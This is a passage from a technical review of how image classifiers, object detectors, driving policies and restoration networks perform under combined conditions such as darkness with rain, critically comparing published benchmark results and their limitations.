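A floor effect could explain part of this dominance. With three shapes and three equally common colours, a classifier that relied on colour alone would be right on one-third of the test images, the same as guessing. Purple backgrounds could then leave its accuracy unchanged. Real classifiers may rely on colour only partly, but the more they do, the less another shift can lower their accuracy.

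The comparison also draws on less evidence than the total number of models suggests. Jeon and colleagues needed training sets of equal size to compare kinds of shift fairly, so they relied mainly on two datasets, the coloured shapes (about 1,090 training images) and photographs of celebrities' faces (about 225). Spurious correlation might be less dominant with more data or with a greater variety of images that break the correlation.

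More importantly, these combinations involve different kinds of shift, not effects that the model has trained on separately. The test sets also contain every combination of values in equal proportions, so their scores cover both familiar and new images. The results therefore support only a general expectation that more shifts do more harm, up to a limit.

Jeon and colleagues' results on remedies are more encouraging. Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, including methods designed for only one. Pretraining on ImageNet raised the accuracy of ResNet18, the study's basic network, from 62.4% to 81.5%, averaged over all shifts in the five datasets with controlled shifts. No specialized training method achieved as large a gain without pretraining.

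### Damage to text, images and sound

*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how corruptions interact in models that answer multiple-choice questions from text, sound, and images or video. The researchers damaged one, two or all three of these channels, for example by deleting words, adding visual noise or muting part of the recording. The test has 273 questions. They tested 14 models on single corruptions and a small set of combinations, and four of these models on a larger set of 29.

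They compared the combined loss with the sum of the single losses, in points. For each of the four models, they averaged the interaction separately for each kind of combination: text with vision, text with sound, vision with sound, and all three. All 16 averages were positive, from 0.94 to 22.62 points, so the combined loss was smaller on average than the sum of the single losses. Five of the 16 were not statistically significant by the usual test. Three of those five were for text with vision, so the evidence is weakest for that pair.

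An average can also hide interactions in both directions. Here are the four combinations of deleted words and visual noise for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, whose clean accuracy was 73.63%:

| Severity of text damage | Severity of visual noise | Addition predicts | Observed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 70.90% | 67.96% | −2.94 |
| 30 | 70 | 68.95% | 63.01% | −5.94 |
| 70 | 30 | 62.79% | 70.37% | +7.58 |
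| 70 | 70 | 60.84% | 65.88% | +5.04 |

None of the four combinations is close to additive. With mild text damage, the combined losses were larger than the sum of the separate losses, and with heavy text damage they were smaller. These opposite effects mostly cancel in the average interaction of +0.94, which makes the losses look nearly additive.

Surprisingly, under heavy visual noise, the model scored higher with heavily damaged text than with mildly damaged text. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in all 14 models. They suggest that obvious damage to the text may lead a model to use the image differently, but their experiment does not establish this. A detector with one camera has no second input, so this explanation would not apply to darkness and rain.

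The floor on accuracy is probably not the main reason for the positive averages. The largest was +22.62 points, for Gemini 3 Flash with all three channels damaged. The sum of the separate effects implied an average accuracy of 54.12% in that case. The model scored 29.36% with only the question and the answer options, so its accuracy could have fallen to the predicted level.

The selection of test items may explain more of the interaction. Human reviewers removed images and recordings that they could no longer interpret, and at the highest severity they rejected 56% of the muted recordings. The recordings they kept probably belonged to easier questions. If the selection differed between single and combined tests, it would distort the interaction. Reviewers rejected only about 2% for visual noise, so this problem should matter less for text with vision.

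Kang and colleagues also compared each combination with the model's lowest score under any single corruption. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, only three of 29 combinations scored lower, by at most 1.09 points. This comparison is strict because the lowest single score came from heavy text damage, and it was the baseline even for combinations with only mild text damage. Mild text damage with heavy visual noise gave 63.01%, which is 7.36 points below the score for heavy visual noise alone.

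### Worse together, and unsafe without being worse

"Worse together" can mean that a model is less accurate under the combined effects than under either one alone, that it is less accurate than a stated rule predicts, or that it misclassifies images it classifies correctly under each effect separately. The classifier with 30% accuracy on rainy nights meets the first definition. Whether it meets the second depends on the rule, and whether it meets the third cannot be determined from average scores.

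None of these claims means that a model failed to generalize. In the invented example in the first section, both models scored 92% on dry days, but on rainy nights the jointly trained reference scored 75% and the model trained on each factor separately scored 55%. Suppose both also score 84% in darkness and 82% in rain. Adding the two drops, of 8 and 10 points, predicts 74% on rainy nights. The interaction is then +1 point for the reference and −19 for the other model. If the reference had also scored 55%, both interactions would be −19, and the likely cause would be that rainy-night images are harder.

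A combined effect can also be less than additive and still unsafe. Suppose a manufacturer requires a detector to miss no more than 25% of distant pedestrians. The detector misses 2% on dry days, 20% in darkness and 20% in rain, so it passes all three tests. Adding the increases from darkness and rain to the dry-day rate gives an expected miss rate of 38% on rainy nights. If the detector misses 35%, the combined effect is less than additive, but the detector still fails the requirement. Another detector might miss 0.1% on dry days, 0.2% in either darkness or rain, and 0.5% in both. Its combined effect is more than additive, because addition gives only 0.3%, but it is far safer on rainy nights than the first detector.

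Combined shifts can also make a model's confidence less reliable. Kang and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. On clean questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 11.5% of its wrong answers with high confidence. That share rose to 28.0% on the most damaging combination of all three channels, and it also rose for the other three models. Although these models' average accuracy losses were smaller than the sum of the separate losses, a safeguard that reacts only to low confidence would have missed a larger share of their errors.

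## What happens to driving systems on rainy nights

Software produced most of the combinations in the experiments above by altering clean images, and several of those experiments did not involve roads. The closest evidence for driving comes from a standard test of object detectors that includes rainy nights and a simulator study of steering that changes up to three conditions at once.

### Clear days in training, rainy nights in testing

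Wu and Deng (2022), in *Single-Domain Generalized Object Detection in Urban Scene via Cyclic-Disentangled Self-Distillation*, introduced a test in which a detector trains under one condition and has to work under others. The detector learns to find seven kinds of object (cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles, bicycles, riders and people) on clear days. The test images, known as the Diverse Weather Dataset, cover five conditions:

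| Condition | Images | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 19,395 for training, 8,313 for testing | BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos |
| Clear night | 26,158 | BDD100K |
| Rainy dusk | 3,501 | BDD100K, with rendering |
| Rainy night | 2,494 | BDD100K, with rendering |
| Foggy day | 3,775 | Foggy Cityscapes and Adverse-Weather |

Both rainy sets come from an earlier paper, *Vector-Decomposed Disentanglement for Domain-Invariant Object Detection* (2021), in which Wu, Liu and colleagues selected images of rainy dusks and rainy nights from BDD100K and then rendered them to make them differ more from clear days. Later papers often shorten this account. *Style-Hallucinated Dual Consistency Learning* (2022), for example, describes the images as "rendered from BDD100K", which could suggest that all the rain is artificial, although according to the original paper the scenes were already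 rainy before rendering.

The rainy-night images probably show real wet roads with real reflections of lamps, which many simulated datasets lack. But a low score on them may be partly due to the rendered rain, so it doesn't reliably measure how well a detector handles real rain in camera images. Some of the fog is also artificial, because Foggy Cityscapes adds rendered fog to street photographs.

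Wu and colleagues trained their detector on unlabelled rainy images as well as labelled clear-day ones. Their "compound" target is the rainy-dusk and rainy-night sets pooled together, and the term doesn't imply that a combination of conditions was missing from training. Wu and Deng's task is harder because their detector gets no images from the test conditions during training.

Several recent detectors score much higher than the early ones. In *CD-FKD*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a detector on clear-day images and then freeze it. They shrink the same images, add corruptions from ImageNet-C, and train a second copy on them to produce the same internal features as the first. *GIFT* (2026) starts from DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabeled images, and trains only a small number of added parameters. It also reports scores for two 2025 methods, SoMA and Cauvis,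 that adapt the same network.

The scores below are mAP, and a predicted box counts only if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The Faster R-CNN detector proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one. A DETR-based detector uses a transformer to predict the set of objects directly.

| Detector | Model type | Clear day | Clear night | Rainy dusk | Rainy night | Foggy day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
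| Baseline in Lee and colleagues | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 54.9 | 36.6 | 27.9 | 12.1 | 32.1 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 62.7 | 47.3 | 42.3 | 23.4 | 40.2 |
| SoMA, 2025 | DETR-based, DINOv2 | 69.4 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 47.6 | 51.0 |
| Cauvis, 2025 | DETR-based, DINOv2 | 73.7 | 61.2 | 64.6 | 47.6 | 56.5 |
| *GIFT*, 2026 | Faster R-CNN, DINOv2 | 73.9 | 61.7 | 64.4 | 47.1 | 54.9 |
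| *GIFT*, 2026 | DETR-based, DINOv2 | 76.0 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 49.9 | 58.3 |

Every detector in the table does worst on rainy nights. Their scores are lower on rainy nights than on clear nights by 67% for the baseline, 51% for Lee and colleagues' detector, and 21% for the better GIFT detector. The baseline, a plain Faster R-CNN, scores 14.2 on rainy nights in GIFT but 12.1 in Lee and colleagues' table, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

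A good score on clear days says surprisingly little about rainy nights. GIFT applies its method to three different pretrained networks:

| Pretrained network | Clear day | Clear night | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 76.0 | 63.3 | 49.9 |
| SAM-Huge | 72.8 | 55.7 | 33.1 |
| EVA02-Large | 71.6 | 49.2 | 35.9 |

The three models' scores are within 4.4 points of one another on clear days but differ by up to 16.8 points on rainy nights. SAM beats EVA02 by 6.5 points on clear nights but scores lower on rainy nights, so an engineer who chose between them by their clear-night scores would pick the worse model for rainy nights.

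GIFT's detector is also slow. The DETR-based version processes 5.21 images per second, so a car at 50 km/h would travel about 2.7 metres between images. All the paper's experiments ran on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. A faster processor or a smaller network would shorten that distance, though a smaller network might be less accurate.

### Pedestrians and cyclists in the averages

The overall score hides a large difference between kinds of object. GIFT reports separate averages for heavy vehicles (buses and trucks), mid-sized vehicles (cars and motorcycles) and a third group of people, riders and bicycles. These are the results with Faster R-CNN detectors:

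| Detector | Objects | Clear night | Rainy night | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Faster R-CNN | Heavy vehicles | 43.3 | 18.7 | −24.6 |
| | Mid-sized vehicles | 33.7 | 17.5 | −16.2 |
| | People, riders, bicycles | 32.2 | 9.0 | −23.2 |
| *GIFT* | Heavy vehicles | 62.9 | 59.0 | −3.9 |
| | Mid-sized vehicles | 61.7 | 50.8 | −10.9 |
| | People, riders, bicycles | 61.0 | 36.8 | −24.2 |

On clear nights, the GIFT detector finds people, riders and bicycles almost as well as it finds buses and trucks. On rainy nights it still finds most of the large vehicles, but its score for people, riders and bicycles falls by 24 points, about as much as the plain detector's. The better pretrained network raises the scores in both conditions but doesn't narrow the gap between clear and rainy nights for this group.

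Size is a plausible reason, because a distant person covers fewer pixels than a bus, so averaging out noise helps less. People and bicycles also rarely carry lamps as bright as a vehicle's. But the clear-night and rainy-night images show different streets, so the people in the rainy set may have been further away or more often partly hidden.

### A test of unseen effects as well as combinations

The standard test uses training images with neither darkness nor rain, so it can't show how a model trained on each separately would perform on a rainy night. A low score could come from darkness or rain being new to the model, from their combination, or from both. The corruptions that Lee and colleagues add during training don't fill this gap, because artificial brightness changes, fog and snow differ from real nights and rain. Networks pretrained on large image collections don't fill it either,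 because those collections may well contain rainy nights, in which case darkness, rain and their combination may not be new to the network.

There is no jointly trained reference model, so the results can't separate the difficulty of the images from a failure to generalize. The usual calculation of the interaction between darkness and rain also requires a score for rain in daylight, but the dataset has no rainy daytime images.

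Rainy dusk is a rough substitute for rain alone. The DETR-based GIFT detector loses 12.7 points on clear nights and 10.1 at rainy dusk, and adding these losses gives a predicted score of 53.2 on rainy nights. Because dusk is already darker than day, the sum counts some of the darkness twice, so the prediction should, if anything, be too low. The actual score was even lower, at 49.9. The same calculation predicts 26.9 for Lee and colleagues' detector, which scored 23.4, and 9.6 for their baseline, which scored 12.1.

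The two stronger detectors therefore lose more performance on rainy nights than the sum of their separate losses from darkness and rain suggests. The baseline loses less than that sum, possibly because it has little performance left to lose. This is weak evidence that darkness and rain interact, because the three sets of images also differ in their streets and traffic, and the rendering may have changed the night images more than the dusk ones.

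*Object Style Diffusion for Generalized Object Detection in Urban Scene* (2024) comes somewhat closer to training on one effect at a time. Its method, GoDiff, uses an image generator to produce training images in the style of another condition and adds them to the clear-day images. The paper reports what happens when it adds one generated condition:

| Generated images added to clear days | Clear night | Rainy dusk | Rainy night |
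|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy day | 31.8 | 26.0 | 12.1 |
| Clear night | 32.6 | 31.0 | 14.6 |
| Rainy dusk | 33.3 | 32.6 | 13.9 |

In the paper, the detector scored 12.1 on rainy nights when trained without night or dusk images. Adding either kind raised that score by only 1.8 to 2.5 points, and generated clear nights helped slightly more than generated rainy dusks. Oddly, the generated clear nights helped least on real clear nights, where the score rose from 31.8 to 32.6, and most at rainy dusk, where it rose from 26.0 to 31.0. The detector may have benefited more from variety in general than from learning about darkness. None of these training sets combines separate sets of dark and rainy images, which single-factor training would require.

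### Five factors in a driving simulator

The Diverse Weather Dataset changes conditions in fixed bundles. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, instead describe each driving environment by five factors and count how many differ from training:

- scene: rural or urban
- season: spring, summer, autumn or winter
- weather: dry, rain or snow
- time: day or night
- other road users: cars or animals

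These values allow 96 combinations, and Mallak and Maalouf test a small fraction of them in VISTA, a simulator that builds its views from recordings of real drives. The driving policy controls the simulated car's steering and speed, so a steering error changes the next camera image. They run 100 attempts in each environment, each lasting at most 200 steps at 30 steps per second, or just under seven seconds. An attempt ends early if, for example, the car crashes or leaves the road.

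Their main policies trained on rural roads on dry summer days with cars. Some learned directly from the pixels. Others received features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, large networks pretrained on other images, and trained only a small policy network on top. The table gives the average success rate by the number of factors that differ from training:

| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
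|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Vision transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| DINO features | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| CLIP features | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% |
| BLIP-2 features | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

The first two policies succeeded in 100% of attempts in their training environment, and most of their decline came with the first change. With three changes, every policy that used pretrained features stayed above 85%, and every policy without them fell below 50%. Mallak and Maalouf say that pretrained features keep performance above about 85% with two changes, but the DINO policy was at 81.9% and the CLIP policy was just under 85%.

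It looks odd that the policies on pretrained features do better with three changes than with two. The detailed results for BLIP-2 explain this. Its average for one change covers five environments, its average for two changes covers seven, and its average for three changes covers only these:

- rural roads on snowy winter days, with animals: 98.7%
- urban roads on dry summer nights, with animals: 86.0%
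- urban roads on rainy summer days, with animals: 84.8%

This policy did worst by far on urban roads on dry days, where it scored 60.6% with cars and 63.6% with animals. Those two environments lower the averages for one and two changes, and the three-change tests include nothing like them. The rise therefore comes from the choice of environments and doesn't show that a third change makes driving easier. The success rate above 85% with three changes is encouraging for pretrained features, but none of those three tests includes rain at night.

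Pretrained features have this advantage but take longer to compute. The vision transformer without them needed about 17 milliseconds per image. DINO features took about 2.4 times as long and CLIP features four times as long. BLIP-2 needed more than 2.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 33 metres. Giving the vision transformer 16 frames at once instead of one, which might help it tell moving rain from a still background, lowered its average across all changed environments from 57.2% to 49.2%.

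### Pairings that amplify or offset each other

Mallak and Maalouf also averaged the drop in success for particular changes, relative to each policy's success in its training environment:

| Change from training | Average drop | Sum of the separate drops |
|---|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% | |
| Day to night | 31.0% | |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% | |
| Dry to moderate rain | 6.9% | |
| Urban and night | 28.6% | 62.2% |
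| Urban, rain and animals | 22.3% | 48.3% |
| Spring to summer and night | 81.0% | |
| Autumn to summer and night | 68.8% | |
| Spring to summer, night and urban | 72.9% | |
| Spring to summer, night and animals | 82.6% | |

Darkness did far more harm than rain. This makes sense because the policy mostly has to follow the road, and it can tolerate rain streaks that would hide a pedestrian from a detector. A 7% drop in this test is weak evidence of how well a car would notice people in the rain.

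Urban roads at night caused a smaller drop than either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may restore edges that darkness would otherwise hide. However, the BLIP-2 policy scored 60.6% on urban roads on dry days, 84.8% at night and 80.7% on rainy days. Street lighting can't explain the 20-point rise in daytime rain, so this explanation is doubtful, or at least incomplete.

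A simpler explanation is that the roads differ. VISTA works from recorded drives, and if the night and rain recordings come from straighter or emptier streets than the dry daytime recording, driving there will be easier whatever the light or weather. The offset between urban roads and darkness may then have more to do with the routes than with how the two changes affect an image. Testing this would require recordings of the same streets under every condition.

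The most harmful pairings combine a change of season with night. Performance dropped 81% when a change from spring to summer was combined with night, which Mallak and Maalouf call strongly more than additive. They don't discuss the drop for spring to summer alone, but the opposite change, from summer to spring, caused a 15.2% drop. If the two season changes have similar effects, adding the separate drops for season and night would give about 46%.

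But this comparison probably mixes different policies. Only a policy trained in spring can show a change from spring to summer. In the comparison of training conditions, that policy was a vision transformer without pretrained features, trained on five recorded drives. The 31% average for night appears to include more robust policies too, such as the BLIP-2 policy, which lost only 7.9% at night. A weak policy could therefore account for much of the apparent interaction between season and darkness.

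Adding the separate drops for darkness and moderate rain gives a predicted combined drop of 37.9%. Mallak and Maalouf don't give a measured figure for this pair in their discussion, and it can't be inferred from the other pairs, because some had drops well below the sum and others apparently well above it.

### Training in several environments

To see whether more varied training helps, Mallak and Maalouf trained the BLIP-2 policy in one, two and three environments. All three runs included rural roads on dry summer days. The second run added rural nights, and the third added urban days as well. Scores are success rates in per cent, and a dash means that the paper's table gives none:

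| Test environment | Rural days | Rural days and nights | Rural days and nights, urban days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, dry day | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Urban, dry day | 60.6 | 70.1 | – |
| Urban, dry night | 84.8 | 89.2 | – |
| Urban, dry night, animals | 86.0 | – | 86.8 |
| Urban, rainy day | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| Urban, rainy day, animals | 84.8 | 81.0 | 94.1 |
| Rural, snowy winter day | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.1 |

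The third run is an example of single-factor training, with scene and time as the factors. Its policy was trained on rural days, rural nights and urban days, but not on urban nights. On urban nights with animals, it scored 86.8%, hardly better than the 86.0% of the policy trained only on rural days. Training on each change separately seems to have helped very little when the changes were combined.

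The test is still weak. Animals were also new to both policies. The table has no score for urban nights with cars after the third run, and it includes no policy trained on urban nights to show what was achievable. With 100 attempts, a difference of a few points could be chance.

Training on the same kind of scene helped more clearly in rain. Adding urban days to the training data raised the score on urban roads in rain from 78.7% to 93.1%, although none of the training environments had rain. But adding rural nights, which included no urban images, raised the score on urban roads on dry days by 9.5 points. As with GoDiff's generated nights, some of the benefit seems to come from more varied training rather than from practice with the specific change being tested.

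The choice of a single training environment also mattered, in a way that makes tests of one change look unreliable. Using vision transformers trained on five drives each, Mallak and Maalouf compared three environments:

| Training environment | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, dry day | 65.5% | 50.0% | 36.3% |
| Spring, dry day | 77.0% | 40.6% | 27.7% |
| Winter, snowy day | 98.0% | 49.1% | 40.5% |

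The policy trained in snow was almost perfect after one change and failed about half the time after two. It scored 32 points higher than the summer policy after one change but slightly lower after two. The rows are not strictly comparable, because changes are relative to the training environment and so the test environments differ. Still, a manufacturer that tested the snow-trained policy on one change at a time would have had no warning that it would fail so often after two.

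More training data helped less than the paper's headline figure suggests. Mallak and Maalouf report a gain of 11.8 points from increasing the training drives from five to 14, but the smaller set came from spring and the larger one from summer. Between the two summer policies, the average rose 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%.

### How datasets label and sample conditions

A dataset can be used to test models on rainy nights only if its labels identify those nights. BDD100K labels weather and time of day separately, so researchers can select images that are both rainy and dark. Other datasets give each image only one condition. ACDC, a dataset of street scenes that Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool published in 2021, contains 4,006 images divided about equally among fog, night, rain and snow, each with a photograph of the same scene in normal conditions. This design is good for comparing the four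 effects, but a rainy night has to be labeled either "rain" or "night", and the score for that category then combines results from rainy nights with results from rain or darkness alone.

Separate labels still leave out a lot. "Rainy" covers drizzle and downpours, and "night" covers lit high streets and unlit country roads. A road can also stay wet long after the rain stops, so an image labeled "clear" can have the same long reflections as one taken in the rain. Mallak and Maalouf list their coarse categories as a limitation and propose finer, possibly continuous ones.

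Rainy-night images appear to be uncommon even in BDD100K, a very large collection. Wu and colleagues' selection from it contains 2,494 rainy-night images, compared with 27,708 from clear days. The later dataset has 26,158 from clear nights, so there is about one rainy-night image for every 10 from clear nights and every 11 from clear days. These counts cover only the images the researchers selected, so the proportions in BDD100K as a whole may differ.

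A random sample of 1,000 images from the clear days, clear nights, rainy dusks and rainy nights in the Diverse Weather Dataset would include about 42 images of rainy nights. If a classifier's accuracy on those 42 images fell by 20 points, its accuracy on the whole sample would fall by only 0.8 points. Using equal numbers of images for each condition, as ACDC does, keeps a rare condition from having so little effect on the average, but the average then no longer reflects how often a car meets each condition. Reporting accuracy separately for each condition avoids both problems.

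### Crash investigations

Official crash records could in principle show whether the combined effects of darkness and rain cause accidents on real roads. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, after four reported crashes in which a car entered an area of reduced visibility with the software on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

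The agency's opening summary lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of causes of reduced visibility. It doesn't mention rain at night or state that any of the crashes involved two effects at once, though glare and dust could easily coincide on a dry road at sunset. Four crashes also aren't enough to estimate how much a condition raises the risk, because that requires knowing how far cars drove in the same condition with the software on without crashing.

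## Restoring the image before recognition

When a detector fails on rainy nights, an engineer can modify the input images rather than the detector. A restoration network estimates how the scene would look on a clear, dry day, and an ordinary detector then runs on the restored image. Training the restoration network requires pairs of degraded and clean images but no labels, so software can generate as many examples as the engineer wants.

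But the restorer is a trained network too. If it was trained on dark images and rainy images separately, a rainy night is outside its training data, just as it would have been outside the detector's.

### A rain remover followed by a brightener

The simplest system chains two restorers, one that removes rain and one that brightens the image. On a rainy night, every stage receives images unlike those it was trained on. The rain remover was trained on daytime streaks but receives a dark, noisy street scene. The brightener was trained on dry nights, and its input contains the streaks and smears that the rain remover left behind. The detector, trained on ordinary photographs, receives an image that both restorers have altered.

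Brightening an image after removing rain also amplifies any rain and noise that remain. In the earlier example, darkness lowered a road's brightness from 0.40 to 0.08 and a headlit streak added 0.30. Suppose the rain remover takes away 80% of the streak, leaving 0.06. The brightener has to multiply by 5 to bring the road back to 0.40, which also raises the remaining streak to 0.30, its strength before removal. Sensor noise of 0.02 becomes 0.10, half the daytime contrast between the pedestrian and the road.

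Brightening first is worse for this streak. Multiplying the pixel's brightness of 0.38 by 5 gives 1.90, but an ordinary image can't store values above 1. The pixel becomes pure white, and no rain remover can calculate what was behind it.

*Multi-Agent Image Restoration* (2025) recommends undoing effects in the reverse of the order they arose, starting with file compression, then camera effects, then scene effects. It does not specify an order within each group. For darkness and rain, the right order depends on whether the streak is near a lamp, so neither order suits a night photograph with streaks both near lamps and far from them. Far from any lamp, darkness dims the streak along with the road, and the pixel in the example has a brightness of 0.14. Brightening it first gives 0.70, the value it would have on a rainy day, and subtracting the streak then gives the correct 0.40.

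*DiTTo* (2026) reports that applying restoration steps in a poor order lowers the quality of the intermediate images and that early errors carry through to the final image. Mason and colleagues' chain of networks was also sensitive to order.

In several recent systems, a software agent chooses which tools to use and in what order. The agent in *An Intelligent Agentic System for Complex Image Restoration Problems* (2024) learned from trial runs on eight pairs of effects, including rain with haze and low light with noise, but not low light with rain. Such agents usually have to run a tool to find out what it does. The agent in *Look Before You Restore* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) first predicts each tool's benefit and risk of harm, then runs the most promising one and discards its output if a separate check finds no improvement. In a controlled comparison, this agent made 42.5% fewer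 tool calls than trial and error and raised PSNR by 0.92 decibels. The comparison supplied reference information about which effects were present, but a car would have to estimate this.

The clearest evidence against chains comes from *Hybrid Agents for Image Restoration* (2025), which compares a system that has only single-effect tools with one that also has tools for mixed effects. The system with mixed-effect tools did significantly better on every measure, particularly with haze and low light. In one example, the single-effect chain failed to brighten a dark image or clear its haze. The paper attributes the difference to the two problems described above: errors that pass from step to step, and inputs unlike those the tools were trained on.

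### OneRestore's scene descriptors

Restoration models designed for combined effects remove all of them in one pass. They still have to identify which effects are present, and they differ mainly in how they do this and how they use the result.

OneRestore, the network that Guo and colleagues trained on images from their equations, uses a scene descriptor, a list of 324 numbers that represents a phrase such as "low+rain":

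1. A text network produces 12 descriptors: one for a clear scene, four for single effects and seven for combinations. The descriptor for a combination starts as the average of the word vectors for its effects, and training then adjusts it.
2. A second network turns the image into a list of the same length and selects the descriptor most similar to it. A user can also choose the descriptor by hand.
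3. Inside the restorer, the descriptor determines how strongly each image feature counts at every stage, so the same photograph gives different results with "low" and with "low+rain".

Training pushes the output towards the clean version of the scene and away from all eleven degraded versions. This discourages the network from turning a dark, rainy image into a bright, rainy one.

The descriptor controls which effects OneRestore removes. This is useful to a photographer but risky in a car, because if the descriptor lists only darkness, OneRestore brightens the image and mostly leaves the rain. Guo and colleagues observed that effects missing from the descriptor became slightly weaker, especially rain and snow, but did not disappear.

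The automatic selector was right for 97.55% of test images. It made mistakes when one effect was faint, for example by labeling haze with snow as haze alone. Average PSNR was 28.47 decibels with the automatic selector and 28.72 with the correct descriptor. Guo and colleagues attribute this 0.25-decibel difference to the wrong selections, which affected only about 54 of the 2,200 images, so those images must have lost an average of about 10 decibels each.

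OneRestore is fast enough for driving. It restores a 1080 by 720 pixel image in 11.5 milliseconds on the researchers' computer, and a car at 50 km/h travels 16 centimetres in that time.

### Sending each image to an expert

MoCE-IR, which *Complexity Experts are Task-Discriminative Learners for Any Image Restoration* (2024) introduced, uses expert routing. A network of this type contains several smaller networks, the experts, and a router that gives each expert a weight based on a description of the image. The output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs:

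output = Σ (weight of expert i) × (output of expert i)

The router usually keeps only the experts with the highest weights, which saves computing time and lets each expert specialize. But it also means that an error in the description can send a rainy-night image to an expert for dry nights.

*UniRestorer* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reduces this risk by using experts of different breadth. It sorts the training images by similarity into 19 narrow groups, 7 broader ones and 1 that contains every image, and trains an expert for each group. The system also estimates how uncertain its description of an image is. It picks the heavy-snow expert for an image that clearly shows heavy snow, and a more general expert when the description is uncertain.

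Adding two broader levels to a smaller version with eight narrow groups raised PSNR by 0.24 decibels for severities like those in training and by 1.10 decibels for harsher ones. General experts therefore seem to help most where the router is least reliable.

### Probing how one effect changes another

Tang and colleagues designed their restorer around the interactions that they had measured in simulated images. An engineer with control over the simulation can add more darkness and see how the snow changes. A car has only one photograph, so their method imitates this experiment inside the network:

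1. It divides the image into windows of 16 by 16 pixels and describes each window by a list of features.
2. For each effect, it learns a direction in this feature space that leads from clean images to images with that effect.
3. A small network estimates the severity of each effect in each window. Training sets these estimates close to zero for clean images and makes them rise as the effect gets stronger.
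4. The method shifts a window's features slightly forwards and backwards along one effect's direction and records how the severity estimates change. With a shift of size α, the response of effect j to effect i is the difference between the two estimates of j, divided by 2α. Four effects give a table of 16 responses.
5. Some response occurs even when only one effect is present. The method therefore looks up the typical responses for single effects of similar severity and subtracts them. What remains is its estimate of the interaction.
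6. The severities, responses and remainders together adjust the features of the restoration network.

Tang and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them and measuring average PSNR on CDD-11, Guo and colleagues' dataset of eleven simulated conditions. The basic network scored 28.98 decibels. Adding the severity estimates raised the score to 30.17, and then adding the responses and remainders raised it to 30.77. About two-thirds of the gain came from estimating how strong each effect was, and one-third from modelling the interactions. Tang and colleagues call modelling these interactions a "fundamental requirement", which is too strong a claim for a gain of 0.60 decibels.

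### Scores for darkness, rain and both

CDD-11 has separate scores for darkness, rain and the two together. The last column gives the score that would result if the squared errors from darkness and rain simply added up:

| Restorer | Darkness | Rain | Both | Both, if errors add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneRestore | 26.48 | 33.40 | 25.58 | 25.68 |
| MoCE-IR | 27.26 | 34.31 | 26.25 | 26.48 |
| Tang and colleagues | 27.29 | 35.21 | 26.95 | 26.64 |

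All three restorers were trained on all eleven conditions, including darkness with rain. This makes them jointly trained references, so their scores don't show whether a restorer can generalize to a combination it wasn't trained on.

The score for both effects together is close to the score for darkness, the harder of the two, mostly because of how PSNR works. MoCE-IR's mean squared error is about 0.0019 in darkness and 0.0004 in rain, so adding the full rain error to the darkness error raises the total by only a fifth, or 0.8 decibels. The actual scores are within 0.31 decibels of this prediction, some above and some below. The prediction is approximate because the published figures average decibels, not squared errors, but the table shows little sign of an interaction between darkness and rain.

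That is not very surprising, because Guo and colleagues' equations add the same streaks at night as by day. Rain may still be harmful in the dark, since PSNR measures the error over the whole image and streaks cover only part of it.

Darkness probably scores low because the restorer has to guess how bright the scene was. If every pixel in an image is too bright by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image has a PSNR of 27.3 decibels, about the same as the best scores for darkness, even if its outlines are perfect. The gap between rain and darkness also appears outside CDD-11. A small version of MoCE-IR scored 37.21 decibels on a standard rain test and 21.68 on a standard low-light test.

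### Four combinations absent from training

Tang and colleagues also built SCD-15, a test that does keep some combinations out of training. It applies every combination of darkness, haze, rain and snow, at three severities, to 2,000 street photographs from Cityscapes, a dataset recorded from cars. The restorers train on the eleven types of condition in CDD-11, so the other four are new to them: rain with snow, darkness with rain and snow, haze with rain and snow, and all four effects at once.

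| Restorer | Eleven familiar conditions | Four new combinations | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCE-IR | 34.8 | 33.39 | 34.43 |
| Tang and colleagues | 38.0 | 35.37 | 37.27 |

The first column can be calculated from the other two because every condition has the same number of test images. Both restorers still work on the new combinations, and Tang and colleagues' method scored higher on all four. But its score fell by 2.6 decibels, compared with 1.4 for MoCE-IR, so its lead shrank from about 3.2 decibels to 2.0. If modelling interactions were the main requirement for handling new combinations, its lead should have grown on them.

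Some of the drop must come from harder images, because the new combinations contain three effects on average and the familiar ones fewer than two. Without a restorer trained on all 15 conditions, we can't tell how much. The restorers had also trained on many parts of the new combinations. For darkness with rain and snow, for example, the training data included darkness with rain and darkness with snow, so only the pairing of rain with snow was new.

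All four new combinations include that pairing. Darkness with rain was in training, so SCD-15 doesn't test a restorer on its first rainy night.

### Restorers trained only on single effects

A direct test would train a restorer on darkness and rain separately and then score it on images that have both. Guo and colleagues compared their method with 14 others, many of which came from work on single effects, but they retrained all 14 on CDD-11, including its combinations. This makes the comparison of designs fair but removes the effect of single-factor training. They ran other networks with the originally published weights on some real photographs, but for these they give example images and no scores.

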